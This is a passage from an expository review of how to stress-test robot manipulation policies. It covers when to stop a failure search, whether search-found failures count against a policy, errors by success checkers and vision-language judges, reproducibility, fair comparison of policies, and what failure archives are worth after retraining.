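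Another rule stops the test when the estimated chance of a discovery falls below a threshold. Lee and Böhme tried this rule on the database program SQLite with a purely random fuzzer and a threshold of 1 in 10,000. The test should have stopped after about five and a half hours. With their improved estimate, the rule stopped it about 20 minutes late, but with the ordinary Good-Turing estimate, the test was running after 24 hours.

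Someone testing a robot policy might stop after 50 tests in a row without a new failure mode. If each test has a 2 per cent chance of revealing an undiscovered mode, the chance that all 50 tests miss it is 36 per cent. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes 149 tests. But this calculation assumes that the 2 per cent stays constant. If the search keeps returning to one weakness, the chance of revealing a new mode may be close to zero, and the tester would then stop because the search was stuck.

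Long experience with fuzzing supports this caution. OSS-Fuzz, a free service, continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects and has helped find thousands of bugs. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, by a security researcher who audited popular projects, describes three that still contained critical, years-old bugs despite long enrollment in OSS-Fuzz.

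## When does a failure found in testing count against the policy?

A failure counts against the policy if a competent policy could have done the task, the test conditions could occur in use, the robot actually failed, and a real robot would fail in the same way. Random testing produces some failures that don't meet all four criteria. An adaptive search can produce hundreds, because it concentrates on whatever is recorded as a failure, whether the cause is a weak policy, an impossible scene, or a faulty success checker.

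### Could any competent policy do the task?

The best evidence that a task is possible is a success in the same scene, either by a person steering the arm by remote control or by another policy. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, for example, fifteen of the seventeen policies failed after one change, but X-VLA usually succeeded. The task was therefore possible, and the fifteen failures count against those policies. If all seventeen had failed, the scores would not have shown whether the task was hard or impossible.

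The success has to come from a comparable robot. A scripted program that gets the exact position of a glass from the simulator may pick it up every time. This shows that the arm can reach and hold the glass, but not that a policy could find it in a camera image.

Q-DEG discards the scenes in which a policy always fails. A tester could instead keep them and have a person or a second policy try them.

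### Could the condition occur in use?

Testers often define a search space by giving each parameter a range and varying the parameters independently. This can produce objects that don't exist. In ROBOGATE, Kim varied the size of an object from 2 to 12 centimetres and its mass from 50 grams to 2 kilograms. A 2-centimetre cube weighing 2 kilograms would be about eleven times as dense as osmium, the densest metal. If all the objects were cubes, about one combination in six would be denser than solid steel. Kim acknowledges that size and mass are linked in reality. A search in this space could fill its archive with small objects that are unrealistically heavy.

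A tester can exclude such combinations with a rule, or reward the search for choosing likely conditions, as adaptive stress testing does. An implausible failure can also lead to a plausible one. Suppose a policy drops the 2-kilogram cube. A steel cube of that size weighs about 63 grams, so the tester can reduce the mass to 63 grams and try again. If the policy still drops the cube, the failure counts against the policy.

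### Did the robot really fail?

Suppose a policy fails in 5 per cent of rollouts. The success checker catches every failure but also wrongly marks 5 per cent of successes as failures. In 1,000 rollouts, it reports the 50 true failures and about 48 false ones, so about half of the reported failures are false. The table shows how this share changes with the policy's true failure rate.

| True failure rate | True failures in 1,000 rollouts | False failures | Share of reported failures that are false |
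|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 17% |
| 5% | 50 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 1% | 10 | 49.5 | 83% |

The same checker is adequate for a weak policy and nearly useless for a very good one.

A search makes the problem worse if the checker's mistakes cluster. Suppose they all occur in the tenth of scenes where the arm hides the object from the camera, and the checker marks half of the successes there as failures. Its average error is still 5 per cent, but it now reports failure in about 52 per cent of rollouts in those scenes and 5 per cent elsewhere. The search will therefore concentrate on those scenes, and nine in ten of the failures it collects there will be false.

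A person can remove false failures by reviewing only the rollouts that the checker marked as failures, which in the first example means watching 98 videos instead of 1,000. To find failures the checker missed, the person has to review a separate sample of the rollouts it passed.

### Vision-language models as judges

On real robots, testers increasingly ask a vision-language model whether a rollout succeeded. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. Each judge received the instruction and either the recording or still images from it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes that a judge gets right, so guessing scores 0.5.

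The best judge, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. If a judge correctly identified 77 per cent of failures and 77 per cent of successes, and the policy failed 5 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the failures the judge reported would actually be successes.

Five of the judges were models trained specifically to detect robot failures. They scored between 0.50 and 0.63, and none did better than the general model it was built from. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6 per cent on an earlier test. About 80 per cent of the recordings in that test were failures, so answering "failure" every time would have scored almost as well. On a balanced sample from the same dataset, RoboFAC-7B labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

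The general-purpose judges seem to err in the other direction, scoring failures as successes. Navasardyan and colleagues read the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-it, the second-best judge, and found that it often included a doubt but still ended in a verdict of success. In one recording, an apple falls on the way to a bowl, but the reasoning describes it as clearly visible inside the bowl. The researchers examined only a small share of one model's errors, without a fixed procedure, so this is suggestive at most. But Gemini also recognised only 40 per cent of 30 staged failures.

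The judges did best when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, and worst when it depended on physical contact. On assembly tasks, which involve a lot of contact, none scored above 0.60. A search that relied on these judges would probably collect cases of the robot picking up the wrong object and overlook slipped grasps and half-inserted pegs. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini's score by 2.3 percentage points on average. A majority vote of the three best judges cost about three times as much as the best judge alone and scored 0.78, compared with 0.76.

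### When the simulator's own rule is wrong

A simulator records exactly where every object is, but someone still has to decide what counts as success. Mensah and Kress-Gazit used SPECOLA to measure how far rollouts were from the threshold between success and failure. On a LIBERO task with two mugs and two plates, π0.5 failed five of 50 rollouts. The benchmark requires the centre of each mug to be less than 30 millimetres horizontally from the centre of its plate. All five failures were within 4 millimetres of the threshold, with both mugs resting on their plates as instructed. Counting them as successes raises π0.5's success rate from 90 to 100 per cent.

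The rule also passes rollouts too early because it checks a single moment. Mensah and Kress-Gazit let OpenVLA-OFT continue for one second after each of its 47 successes on the same task. The mugs stayed correctly placed for the whole second in only 16 of them. In one rollout, the mug touched the plate while the gripper still held it, and the robot then lifted it again.

Failures with the same score can also have different causes. In RoboDojo's bowl-stacking task, π0.5 failed in six of 25 layouts, and each failure scored 15 points out of 100. SPECOLA scored each requirement separately. In one layout, the bowls were stacked correctly but the arms did not return to their starting position. In another, the arms returned but the bowls had tipped over. The other four layouts failed both requirements. Demonstrations of better stacking would not help with the first failure, and a buyer might not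 care about it.

Adding a safety requirement can turn successful rollouts into failures. Mensah and Kress-Gazit took their 140-newton limit on contact forces from a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. On a task that includes turning on a stove, 47 of π0.5's 50 successful rollouts broke the limit, each time while a finger was pressing the stove's button. When they allowed forces of up to 280 newtons for no more than half a second, 12 rollouts broke the rule. A search using the 140-newton limit would find violations almost everywhere on this task unless the button had its own limit.

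### Comparing a policy with itself

Metamorphic testing avoids some of these problems by checking whether a policy behaves consistently when the tester changes something that should not matter. Software testers developed it for programs whose correct output is hard to determine, and Valle and colleagues applied it to vision-language-action models (VLAs) in 2026.

For example, a tester runs a policy on "pick up the mug", repaints the wall behind the table and runs it again. The gripper should follow nearly the same path. If it swings 10 centimetres to the left, the tester has found a fault without defining a successful grasp. Comparing the two runs also helps to show that the task is possible, because the wall's colour doesn't affect whether the robot can physically pick up the mug.

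Many policies move the robot slightly differently on each run, so the tester has to measure this variation first. If repeated runs in the unchanged scene differ by up to 2 centimetres, a 1-centimetre difference after the repainting is not evidence that the repainting had an effect. Even a larger difference may be harmless if the robot took another good route.

The policy in *LIBERO-PRO* that reached for a missing bottle would pass many consistency tests, because it hardly responded to the scene. The tester therefore also needs changes that should alter the robot's movement in a predictable way. If the mug moves 5 centimetres to the right, the point where the gripper closes should too.

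### ROBOGATE's map of failures

ROBOGATE shows that a large map of failures can still reveal little about a policy. In the 20,000 evenly spread tests, Kim's scripted program succeeded 33.3 per cent of the time on the two-fingered arm and 74.3 per cent on the arm with a suction cup. In the 10,000 further tests on the two-fingered arm, which targeted success rates of 30 to 70 per cent, it succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time.

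Kim fitted a logistic regression to the results for the two-fingered arm. This is a formula that converts a weighted sum of the parameters into a probability. The points where success and failure are equally likely form the failure boundary. For the friction coefficient *μ* and the mass *m* in kilograms, the boundary is

*μ* = (1.469 + 0.419*m*) / (3.691 − 1.400*m*).

An object weighing 100 grams needs a friction coefficient of about 0.43 for an even chance of success, and one weighing 900 grams needs 0.76. Above about 1.4 kilograms, the required friction is higher than any value in the tests.

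Kim recommends using the arm only for objects with a friction coefficient above 0.49 and a mass below 0.94 kilograms. These limits allow a 900-gram object with a coefficient of 0.5, which falls on the failing side of the boundary given by the equation. Even on the boundary, the program fails half the time, while ROBOGATE's own standard for deployment is a success rate of at least 92 per cent.

The evidence that the second round of testing improved the map is weak. Kim measures the model by its AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. The AUC rose from 0.754 with the first round alone to 0.780 with both rounds, but the second model also had twice as much data. For comparison, Kim gives an AUC of 0.754 for 20,000 evenly spread tests, the same figure reported elsewhere for the first 10,000. The figure for concentrating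 all the tests near the boundary is only an estimate. Kim also describes the second round's 31.1 per cent coverage of the intended zone as a moderate improvement, although the figure given for comparison is higher, at about 40 per cent.

Both arms did badly with objects heavier than 0.935 kilograms, so Kim concludes that the difficulty comes from the task rather than from a particular arm. If the grippers are too weak to hold such objects, no policy could do better. A buyer would still need to know about this hardware limit, but it would not count against the policy.

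### A score of 97.65 per cent in one simulator and zero in another

*ROBOGATE*'s main claim is that academic benchmark scores do not predict whether a VLA policy is ready for industry. Kim trained NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 on LIBERO's spatial suite, where it then succeeded in 97.65 per cent of rollouts. The same saved version of the policy succeeded in none of ROBOGATE's 68 industrial scenarios, which run in a different simulator.

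*ROBOGATE* is a preprint from a company, AgentAI, and argues that robot makers need the kind of testing that ROBOGATE provides. Its VLA results have also changed between versions. An earlier version reports that Octo-Small, a small open robot policy, passed 21 of the 68 scenarios. According to a note in that version, the figures came from code that imitated Octo-Small's expected behaviour, based on published results. In the latest version, Octo-Small and the other six VLAs all pass none, while the scripted program's score has risen from 94 to 100 per cent.

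GR00T failed all 68 attempts, so its true success rate in such scenarios is probably below about 4 per cent, and chance does not explain the result. The scripted program's perfect score shows that the arm can do the tasks. The remaining explanations are a weakness in the policy and a mismatch in the set-up, and both are plausible.

A failure in ROBOGATE may reflect a weakness in the policy. Zhou and colleagues saw success fall almost to zero within LIBERO itself when they moved the objects or modified the task. A policy that had learned only LIBERO's scenes could fail in ROBOGATE for the same reason, even if the change of simulator had no effect.

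There is reason to suspect a mismatch, because much more than the simulator changed. In the VLA interface that Kim describes, the camera looks down on the workspace from above, an example instruction asks for a red block on a green target, and the software scales the policy's output so that the gripper moves at most 2 centimetres per step. If GR00T learned with a different scale, all its movements would be too long or too short. Kim lists the 2-centimetre scale among the reasons why VLAs lack precision, but the scale is part of the test interface. Since all seven policies score zero, it is natural to suspect a fault in something they share.

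Three controls would help to separate the explanations:

- Send the recorded movements from a LIBERO demonstration through ROBOGATE's interface. If the arm follows the wrong path, the interface is at fault and no policy's score means anything.
- Rebuild a LIBERO scene in ROBOGATE's simulator, with the same objects, camera and instruction. If GR00T succeeds there, the new simulator is not the cause.
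- Train GR00T on some of ROBOGATE's scenes and test it on others. If it succeeds, the original zero came from a lack of suitable training.

Without such controls, the result supports only the claim that this checkpoint does not work in ROBOGATE without further adaptation. That would matter to a buyer who planned to use it unadapted. The result cannot show that LIBERO scores fail to predict industrial performance in general, because all seven scores are zero, which leaves no differences to predict.

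ROBOGATE also gives each policy a "confidence score" out of 100, which Kim presents as a way to tell unsuccessful policies apart. GR00T got 49, with no collisions, while another VLA, SmolVLA, got 1, with 66 collisions. But a robot that never moved would also get the 25 points for avoiding collisions. GR00T's score is hard to reconcile with the published scoring weights, under which a policy with no successes can get at most 45 points.

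### Does the failure recur on a real robot?

There is little direct evidence on how often failures found in simulation recur on hardware. Srikanth and colleagues repeated four instructions on a real arm and found roughly the same order of difficulty as in simulation. The Gemini Robotics Team reproduced two hand-picked mistakes using props. These cases show that failures found in simulation can also occur in reality, but they do not establish how often this happens.

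To measure that rate, a tester needs to rerun scenes that passed in simulation as well as scenes that failed. Suppose a real robot fails in 12 of 20 scenes that failed in simulation. If it also fails in 12 of 20 scenes that passed, the simulator is no help in predicting where the robot will fail. If it fails in only 3 of the 20 that passed, the simulator is a good guide, but those three scenes still matter because a search run entirely in simulation would not have reported them.

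Kim plans a test of this kind, with 500 trials on a real two-fingered arm in conditions that were either safe or dangerous in simulation. The main question is whether the boundary equation's exact values hold or only its general shape. Kim cites earlier work suggesting that the factors that cause failure carry over to real robots more reliably than the exact thresholds do. If so, ROBOGATE's finding that heavy, slippery objects are difficult may well hold on a real arm, but an operator should not rely on a friction limit of 0.49 before someone has tested it there.

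## Can tests found by search be rerun and used to compare policies?

Testers can rerun a failing scene if they have saved enough detail, and they can collect such scenes into a suite for checking later versions of a policy. Ranking policies with these scenes is harder, because a scene found by searching for one policy's failures puts that policy at a disadvantage. Testing every policy in the same new, randomly chosen scenes gives a fairer ranking.

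### Repeating a test, a search or a finding

The records a second tester needs depend on whether they want to repeat a single test, repeat the whole search, or check a finding such as "this policy often fails in dim light".

| To repeat | The first tester has to save |
|---|---|
| One test | The complete test condition, the random seeds, the simulator version, the saved version of the policy (its checkpoint) with all its settings, and the success checker |
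| The search | Everything above, plus the search program with its settings and seeds, the budget, and a log of every test in order, including the successes |
| The finding | A precise statement of the finding, the rule for drawing conditions, the number of rollouts and the rule for stopping |

If a policy chooses its movements partly at random, repeating a test exactly requires the original random seeds as well as the saved scene. If the policy fails in that scene three times out of four, a single rerun with a new seed has a one in four chance of succeeding, and the tester might wrongly dismiss the failure. An engineer can rerun the test with the original seeds to help find the cause, provided that the simulator gives identical results each time, and with new seeds to see how often the failure happens.

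A test on a real robot can't be repeated exactly from a saved random seed. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tests policies on hardware in an original environment and a reproduction of it, with five trials per task. With so few trials, a policy that succeeds 60 per cent of the time in both environments would, by chance, have results that differ by two or more successes about one time in three.

Searches are harder to repeat than single tests because early results affect later choices. FATE-VLA refits its surrogate after each rollout, so one different outcome near the start can change all the scenes that follow. Kim gives the seed for each round of ROBOGATE's tests. With the same program, another tester could use the first seed to recreate the evenly spread conditions, but recreating the focused ones takes both the second seed and the first round's results, which affect their range. After a preliminary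 analysis, Kim also reserved 30 per cent of the focused tests for slippery objects of at least half a kilogram, a choice that can't be recovered from the seeds.

Researchers can check a finding without repeating the original tests. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that testers describe each type of failure and report how often it occurred, so that others have a baseline. In their example, six policies trained on the same data had to handle a bowl. One missed the bowl nine times, while three others never did. Another laboratory could check that difference with its own bowl and table.

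### A separate search for each policy

Comparing two policies in the simplest way, by running the same search against each and comparing the hit rates, can mislead. In tests by Kanwal and colleagues, GR00T-N1.6 and EO-1 failed almost equally often in random scenes, but GR00T's hit rate was about five percentage points higher when the sorting rule with a random forest chose the scenes.

GR00T's failures may simply be easier for a random forest to predict. Such a search finds failures more easily in a policy that fails only when the target is a spoon than in one that fails equally often in scattered, unrelated scenes.

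Luck also affects the results, because one search run may find a weakness early and another may miss it. A fair comparison therefore gives every policy the same search budget and repeats each search several times, as Kanwal and colleagues did with ten runs per method. Repetition averages out the luck, but the result still measures how easily one particular search method can make each policy fail.

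### Two policies and two archives

A tester can also save the failures found against each policy in a separate archive and run both policies on both archives. Suppose policies A and B attempt the same 1,000 random scenes and, for simplicity, each policy always gets the same result in the same scene. Both fail in 60 scenes, only A fails in 40 and only B fails in 140, so A's failure rate is 10 per cent and B's is 20 per cent.

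Suppose first that each archive is a fair sample of one policy's failures. The table shows how often each policy fails in each archive.

| | A's archive | B's archive | Both archives, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A fails | 100% | 30% | 65% |
| Policy B fails | 60% | 100% | 80% |

On A's archive alone, A looks much worse than B, although it is twice as reliable. The useful comparison is between the two figures where a policy meets the other's failures. B fails in 60 per cent of A's archive, and A fails in 30 per cent of B's. Their ratio, 2, equals the ratio of the true failure rates:

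*P*(B fails | A fails) / *P*(A fails | B fails) = *P*(B fails) / *P*(A fails).

This holds because one figure on the left is the 60 shared failures divided by A's total, and the other is the same 60 divided by B's total. Pooling equal numbers from each archive ranks the policies correctly for the same reason.

A search doesn't take a fair sample of a policy's failures. Suppose the search against policy A keeps finding failures caused by glare, which hardly affects policy B, while the search against B happens to find many failures that the two policies share.

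| | A's archive | B's archive | Both archives, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A fails | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Policy B fails | 20% | 100% | 60% |

B now looks better in the pooled archive, although the policies have not changed. Pooling removes the unfairness of using only one policy's failures, but it does not correct for what each search happened to concentrate on.

*Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) searched for changes that make one model fail and then tried them on other models. Changes found against the model noscrewSCDM made origSCDM fail 29.8 per cent of the time, while changes found against origSCDM made noscrewSCDM fail 16.6 per cent of the time. If both sets were fair samples, origSCDM would fail about 1.8 times as often as noscrewSCDM. But when random search found the changes against noscrewSCDM, origSCDM failed only 16.0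 per cent of the time, so the choice of search method nearly doubled its failure rate.

A third model, fixtureSCDM, failed under only 0.8 and 2.4 per cent of the changes that had made the other two fail. An archive of failures found in weak models may therefore be little help in predicting where a strong model fails.

### Do failures carry over from one policy to another?

An archive is more useful for comparing policies if its scenes are hard for policies in general, not just for one. The evidence that search finds such scenes is mixed. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, the search used only the failures of one model, 3D-Diffuser, but the instructions it found often made a second model, GR-1, fail too. GR-1 performed better with ordinary rephrasing, probably because its training data were more diverse.

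*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) provides contrary evidence for individual scenes. It tested an agent based on GPT-6 Astra that hands parts of each task to a robot policy, running it with two different policies on the same 510 scenes. Both versions failed in 164 scenes, close to the roughly 168 expected if they had failed independently within each task. Once the task was known, a failure by one version was therefore almost no help in predicting whether the other would fail in that scene.

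An archive of those failures would be little better than new scenes from the same difficult tasks. But the failures did not come from a search, which might have found scenes that are hard for both policies. A tester can check by running the second policy on the archive and on random scenes from the same tasks. Only a higher failure rate on the archive would show that its scenes are especially hard.

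### Fairer ways to compare

One option is to search for failures in policies outside the comparison, keep the resulting set of tests fixed, and run every compared policy on it. No compared policy then faces tests chosen from its own results. The set can still be unfair if one compared policy shares training data or a base model with a policy used in the search, because the two may share weaknesses.

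Freezing means that nobody adds, drops or repairs scenes after seeing the scores. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a fixed suite built from LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, is a good model for this. It runs automatic checks on its 8,000 cases, for example that the objects are visible and properly supported. It repairs faulty scenes before the final scoring and uses the same cases in all fourteen policy evaluations. The checks do not prove that every task is possible, and a human review of this is incomplete.

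To rank policies by how often they fail, the tester needs fresh scenes drawn at random from the deployment distribution. In the example of A and B, 200 shared random scenes would include, on average, eight in which only A fails and 28 in which only B fails. If the policies were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than one time in 800. The tester can then keep the archives for showing where each policy fails. When failures are too rare for random tests to find enough of them, the tester can run both policies on the same weighted tests instead.

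### Fixed suites can be hard to reproduce too

A fixed list of scenes does not guarantee a reproducible score. Choi, Lee and colleagues (*vla-eval*, 2026) built a single program for running VLAs on 14 simulated benchmarks. They checked it against published scores on three of them, using the code of six policies.

The reproduced scores were mostly close to the published ones. On LIBERO, five of the six policies scored within one percentage point of their published results. The sixth, GR00T N1.6, scored 2.1 points lower, but that test used a community checkpoint. On SimplerEnv, three policies scored 1, 6 and 8 points below their published results. The policy with the 6-point gap had only 96 rollouts, so chance could explain the difference.

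Getting that close was difficult, because papers often leave out settings that have a large effect.

| Policy and suite | Mistake | Score with the right setting (%) | Score with the mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, LIBERO | Wrong source for the robot's own position data | 97.8 | 42 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO's goal suite | Different convention for rotations | 97 | 83 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO's long suite | Different convention for rotations | 95 | 56 |

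Another mistake, confusing two kinds of policy output, gave a score of zero. Some policies output the position the gripper should reach, while others output how far it should move. Both outputs are lists of seven numbers, so a mix-up can't be detected from the data. If a program treats positions as movements, the errors accumulate and the robot drifts away. A fault like this could also produce a string of zeros like ROBOGATE's.

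Choi and colleagues found these faults only by comparing intermediate values with those from the original code. Their program records its version, the benchmark settings and the result of every rollout. An adaptive search needs the same record plus the search state.

The team also compiled a leaderboard of 657 published results on 17 benchmarks, compared with the 14 its program can run. An AI agent extracted the results from 1,704 papers and a person reviewed every entry, but nobody reran the policies to verify them. Of more than 509 models, 81 per cent have results on only one benchmark, so the leaderboard supports few broad comparisons.

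Fixed suites are faster to rerun because their tests can run in parallel. Choi and colleagues cut the time for 2,000 LIBERO rollouts from about 14 hours to 18 minutes by running 50 copies of the simulator at once and batching the policy's calculations. FATE-VLA could not speed up a single search this way because its choice of each scene depends on earlier results, though a tester could run ten repeated searches side by side.

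### Giving up identical conditions

Scenes for real robots are hard to reproduce in different laboratories or months apart. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) matches conditions only within each pair of rollouts. A central server picks two policies at random and does not tell the evaluator which they are. The evaluator sets up any scene, writes any instruction and runs the two policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions. They then score each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and say which policy they prefer and why.

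Evaluators at seven universities made 612 such comparisons between seven policies. A standard way to turn preferences into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy a strength *θ* and assumes that

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*θ*_B − *θ*_A)).

If A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time, the model predicts that A beats C about 84 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared A and C directly. Atreya and colleagues add terms for the difficulty of the task and for each policy's strengths on different kinds of task. Without these terms, a task that both policies find easy would look like evidence that they are equally good.

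RoboArena is a little like an adaptive search, because its evaluators may choose harder scenes as policies improve. But the evaluators do not know which policies they are about to test, so they cannot easily aim a scene at one policy's weakness, a safeguard missing from searches against a named policy.

To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, totaling 4,284 rollouts. RoboArena's ranking matched the ranking from this full set more closely than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 tasks and 44 rollouts per policy did. RoboArena's ranking was already accurate after 100 comparisons.

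However, the check favours RoboArena because the full set used the tasks and scenes that RoboArena's evaluators had chosen, and two of every seven rollouts in it came from the pairwise comparisons. The result shows that pairwise trials can recover a ranking without testing every policy on every task. It is weaker evidence that the ranking would hold in homes or factories.

Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that letting evaluators choose scenes makes it hard to vary one condition at a time, so their design cannot easily show whether a policy fails because of the camera angle or the object's position. They also did not test how well the ranking would hold up if evaluators deliberately gave misleading answers.

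### How a comparison can stop early

A tester may want to stop as soon as one policy is clearly better, whether the scenes come from a shared list or a random draw. STEP, a method from Snyder and colleagues, allows this without raising the risk of a false verdict, because the tester fixes the stopping rules before the first trial.

For each possible score, such as seven successes against two after ten pairs of trials, a program calculates how likely that score would be if the policies were equally good. The calculation covers a range of shared success rates, because the tester doesn't know the true one. The program then marks the least likely scores as stopping points until their total probability reaches the allowed risk of a false verdict. Snyder and colleagues spread this risk evenly over the planned trials. With a 5 per cent risk and a maximum of 50 pairs, each pair adds 0.1 percentage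 points, so the risk of a false verdict by the tenth pair is at most 1 per cent.

The table shows some of their results. The risk limit was 5 per cent on the real robots and 1 per cent in simulation.

| Task | Success rates (%) | Maximum pairs | Pairs STEP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel, real robot | 56 and 92 | 50 | 19 |
| Fold a towel, real robot | 56 and 92 | 500 | 23 |
| Put a carrot on a plate, real robot | 68 and 76 | 100 | No verdict |
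| Put an aubergine in a basket, simulation | 40.0 and 56.4 | 500 | 131 |
| Stack cubes, simulation | 0 and 3.0 | 500 | 225 |

Raising the maximum from 50 to 500 pairs delayed the decision on the towel task by only four pairs, so testers lose little by setting a high maximum in case the policies perform similarly. The test reached no decision on the carrot task because 100 pairs were too few to confirm an 8-point gap. Across several simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 pairs, while two earlier sequential methods needed 554 and 578.

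*Beyond Binary Success* uses a different stopping rule, which works like a bet on the new policy. The evidence *X* starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the program updates it:

*X* ← *X* × [1 + *ξ* × (new policy's score − old policy's score)].

The scores run from 0 to 1, and *ξ* is the size of the bet, which can depend on earlier results but not on the current one. The tester stops and declares the new policy better if *X* reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the acceptable risk. A risk of 5 per cent gives a threshold of 20.

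Suppose *ξ* is 0.5 and the new policy keeps scoring 0.9 against the old policy's 0.3. Each pair multiplies *X* by 1.3, so *X* passes 20 after 12 pairs. If the new policy is no better, *X* does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore check *X* after every pair and still keep the risk of wrongly concluding that the new policy is better to at most 5 per cent.

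Partial credit for completed steps makes the differences between policies clearer. On five simulated tasks, a fixed test with pass or fail scores would have taken 2,000 rollouts. STEP needed 1,280, and the new method, using partial credit, needed 598. On real robots, the fixed test would have taken 500 rollouts, while STEP needed 376 and the new method 286. Another method that uses partial credit needed 260 on the real robots, so the finer scores account for much of the reduction, not this particular stopping rule. The study also reanalysed four of RoboArena's policies and told them all apart.

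Both methods assume that scenes are drawn independently, and an adaptive search violates that assumption. Suppose two policies are equally good overall, but one does better in glare and the other in clutter. If the search starts to favor scenes with glare, evidence for the first policy will keep growing, and the tester will declare it better. Drawing scenes at random from a frozen archive avoids this problem, but the result then applies only to the archive.

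### What the archive is worth after retraining

Developers usually want a failure archive so they can improve the policy. Once they have trained on its scenes, the archive becomes a regression suite, a set of known problems to recheck with each new version. Success on the suite shows that the training worked on those problems, but it is no longer evidence about problems that nobody has found.

*RoboCoEvo* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) followed three policies through two rounds of this process in simulation. An AI agent, GPT-6 Astra, reviews a sample of each policy's failed rollouts and groups them into failure modes. For each mode, it writes a detector that finds the moment of failure in a recording and a recovery program that completes the failed step from there. The policy is trained on the successful recoveries and then acts alone.

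Success rose from 79 to 93 per cent on RoboTwin, a suite of 50 tasks for two-armed robots, and from 79 to 91 per cent on ten kitchen tasks from RoboCasa. On six long household tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, it rose from 23 to 34 per cent. Qi and colleagues searched for failures using seeds used in neither training nor the official tests. The gains therefore carry over to new scenes, but the tasks were the same throughout. The experiment does not show whether the policies would do better on tasks outside the training or on a real robot.

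The detectors also show how quickly an archive goes out of date. In the first round, they assigned 94 to 97 per cent of failed rollouts to the correct failure mode. On the retrained policies, the figure fell to between 54 and 72 per cent, and the agent had to revise the detectors to restore their accuracy.

The results on RoboTwin show what an old list of failures can hide. The agent revised the list before the second round.

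| Policy | Success (%) | Failed in a listed way (%) | Failed in another way (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79 | 18.8 | 2.1 |
| After one round | 90 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| After two rounds, revised list | 93 | 5.8 | 1.7 |

After one round of retraining, the listed failures had fallen by two-thirds, while unlisted failures had nearly doubled, rising from a tenth of all failures to four-tenths. A developer who checked only the old list would have put the policy's failure rate at 6 per cent, when it was 10 per cent. The pattern was weaker on BEHAVIOR-1K and absent on RoboCasa, where unlisted failures fell by half.

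The experiment also compared training on failures with training on the same amount of ordinary successful data, a control that Liao and colleagues lacked. On one task, picking up trash, the original policy succeeded in 17 of 40 attempts, the version trained on extra successes in 14, and the version trained on recoveries from failures in 23. This favours training on failures, though 40 attempts on one task are not many. The result also depended on how the failures were corrected. When a separate agent corrected each one in its own way, the policy succeeded in only 8 of 40 attempts, which Qi and colleagues attribute to inconsistent demonstrations.

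Whether a higher score carries over to new situations depends on how much the test differs from the training. *SEAR* (2026) practised on LIBERO with control programs written by an AI agent. One such policy scored 94.4 per cent in LIBERO's own test scenes, 66.0 per cent with simulated hardware faults and 47.7 per cent with the scene changes from LIBERO-PRO. On a real robot, the success rate was higher during practice than in the test, because the agent reset the scenes itself and rarely created difficult starting positions.

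To test whether a retrained policy can handle failures it was not trained on, the tester should keep whole groups of similar failures out of training. Setting aside a random part of the archive is not enough. If a search has found 50 scenes with a mug near the edge of the table, a random split puts some of them in the training data and near copies in the test. *F4R* (2026) tests each retrained policy on both its previous failures and new configurations, and adds any remaining or new failures to the next round. Once those enter training, the next test of unseen failures needs new scenes.

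An archive needs repeated trials even when it is used as a regression suite. A policy that succeeds 95 per cent of the time in each of 100 archived scenes will fail in about five of them on each run, usually a different five. A developer who treats every new failure as a regression will waste time investigating failures that the retraining did not cause. Rerunning those five scenes ten times each takes only 50 rollouts and shows which failures, if any, are new weaknesses.
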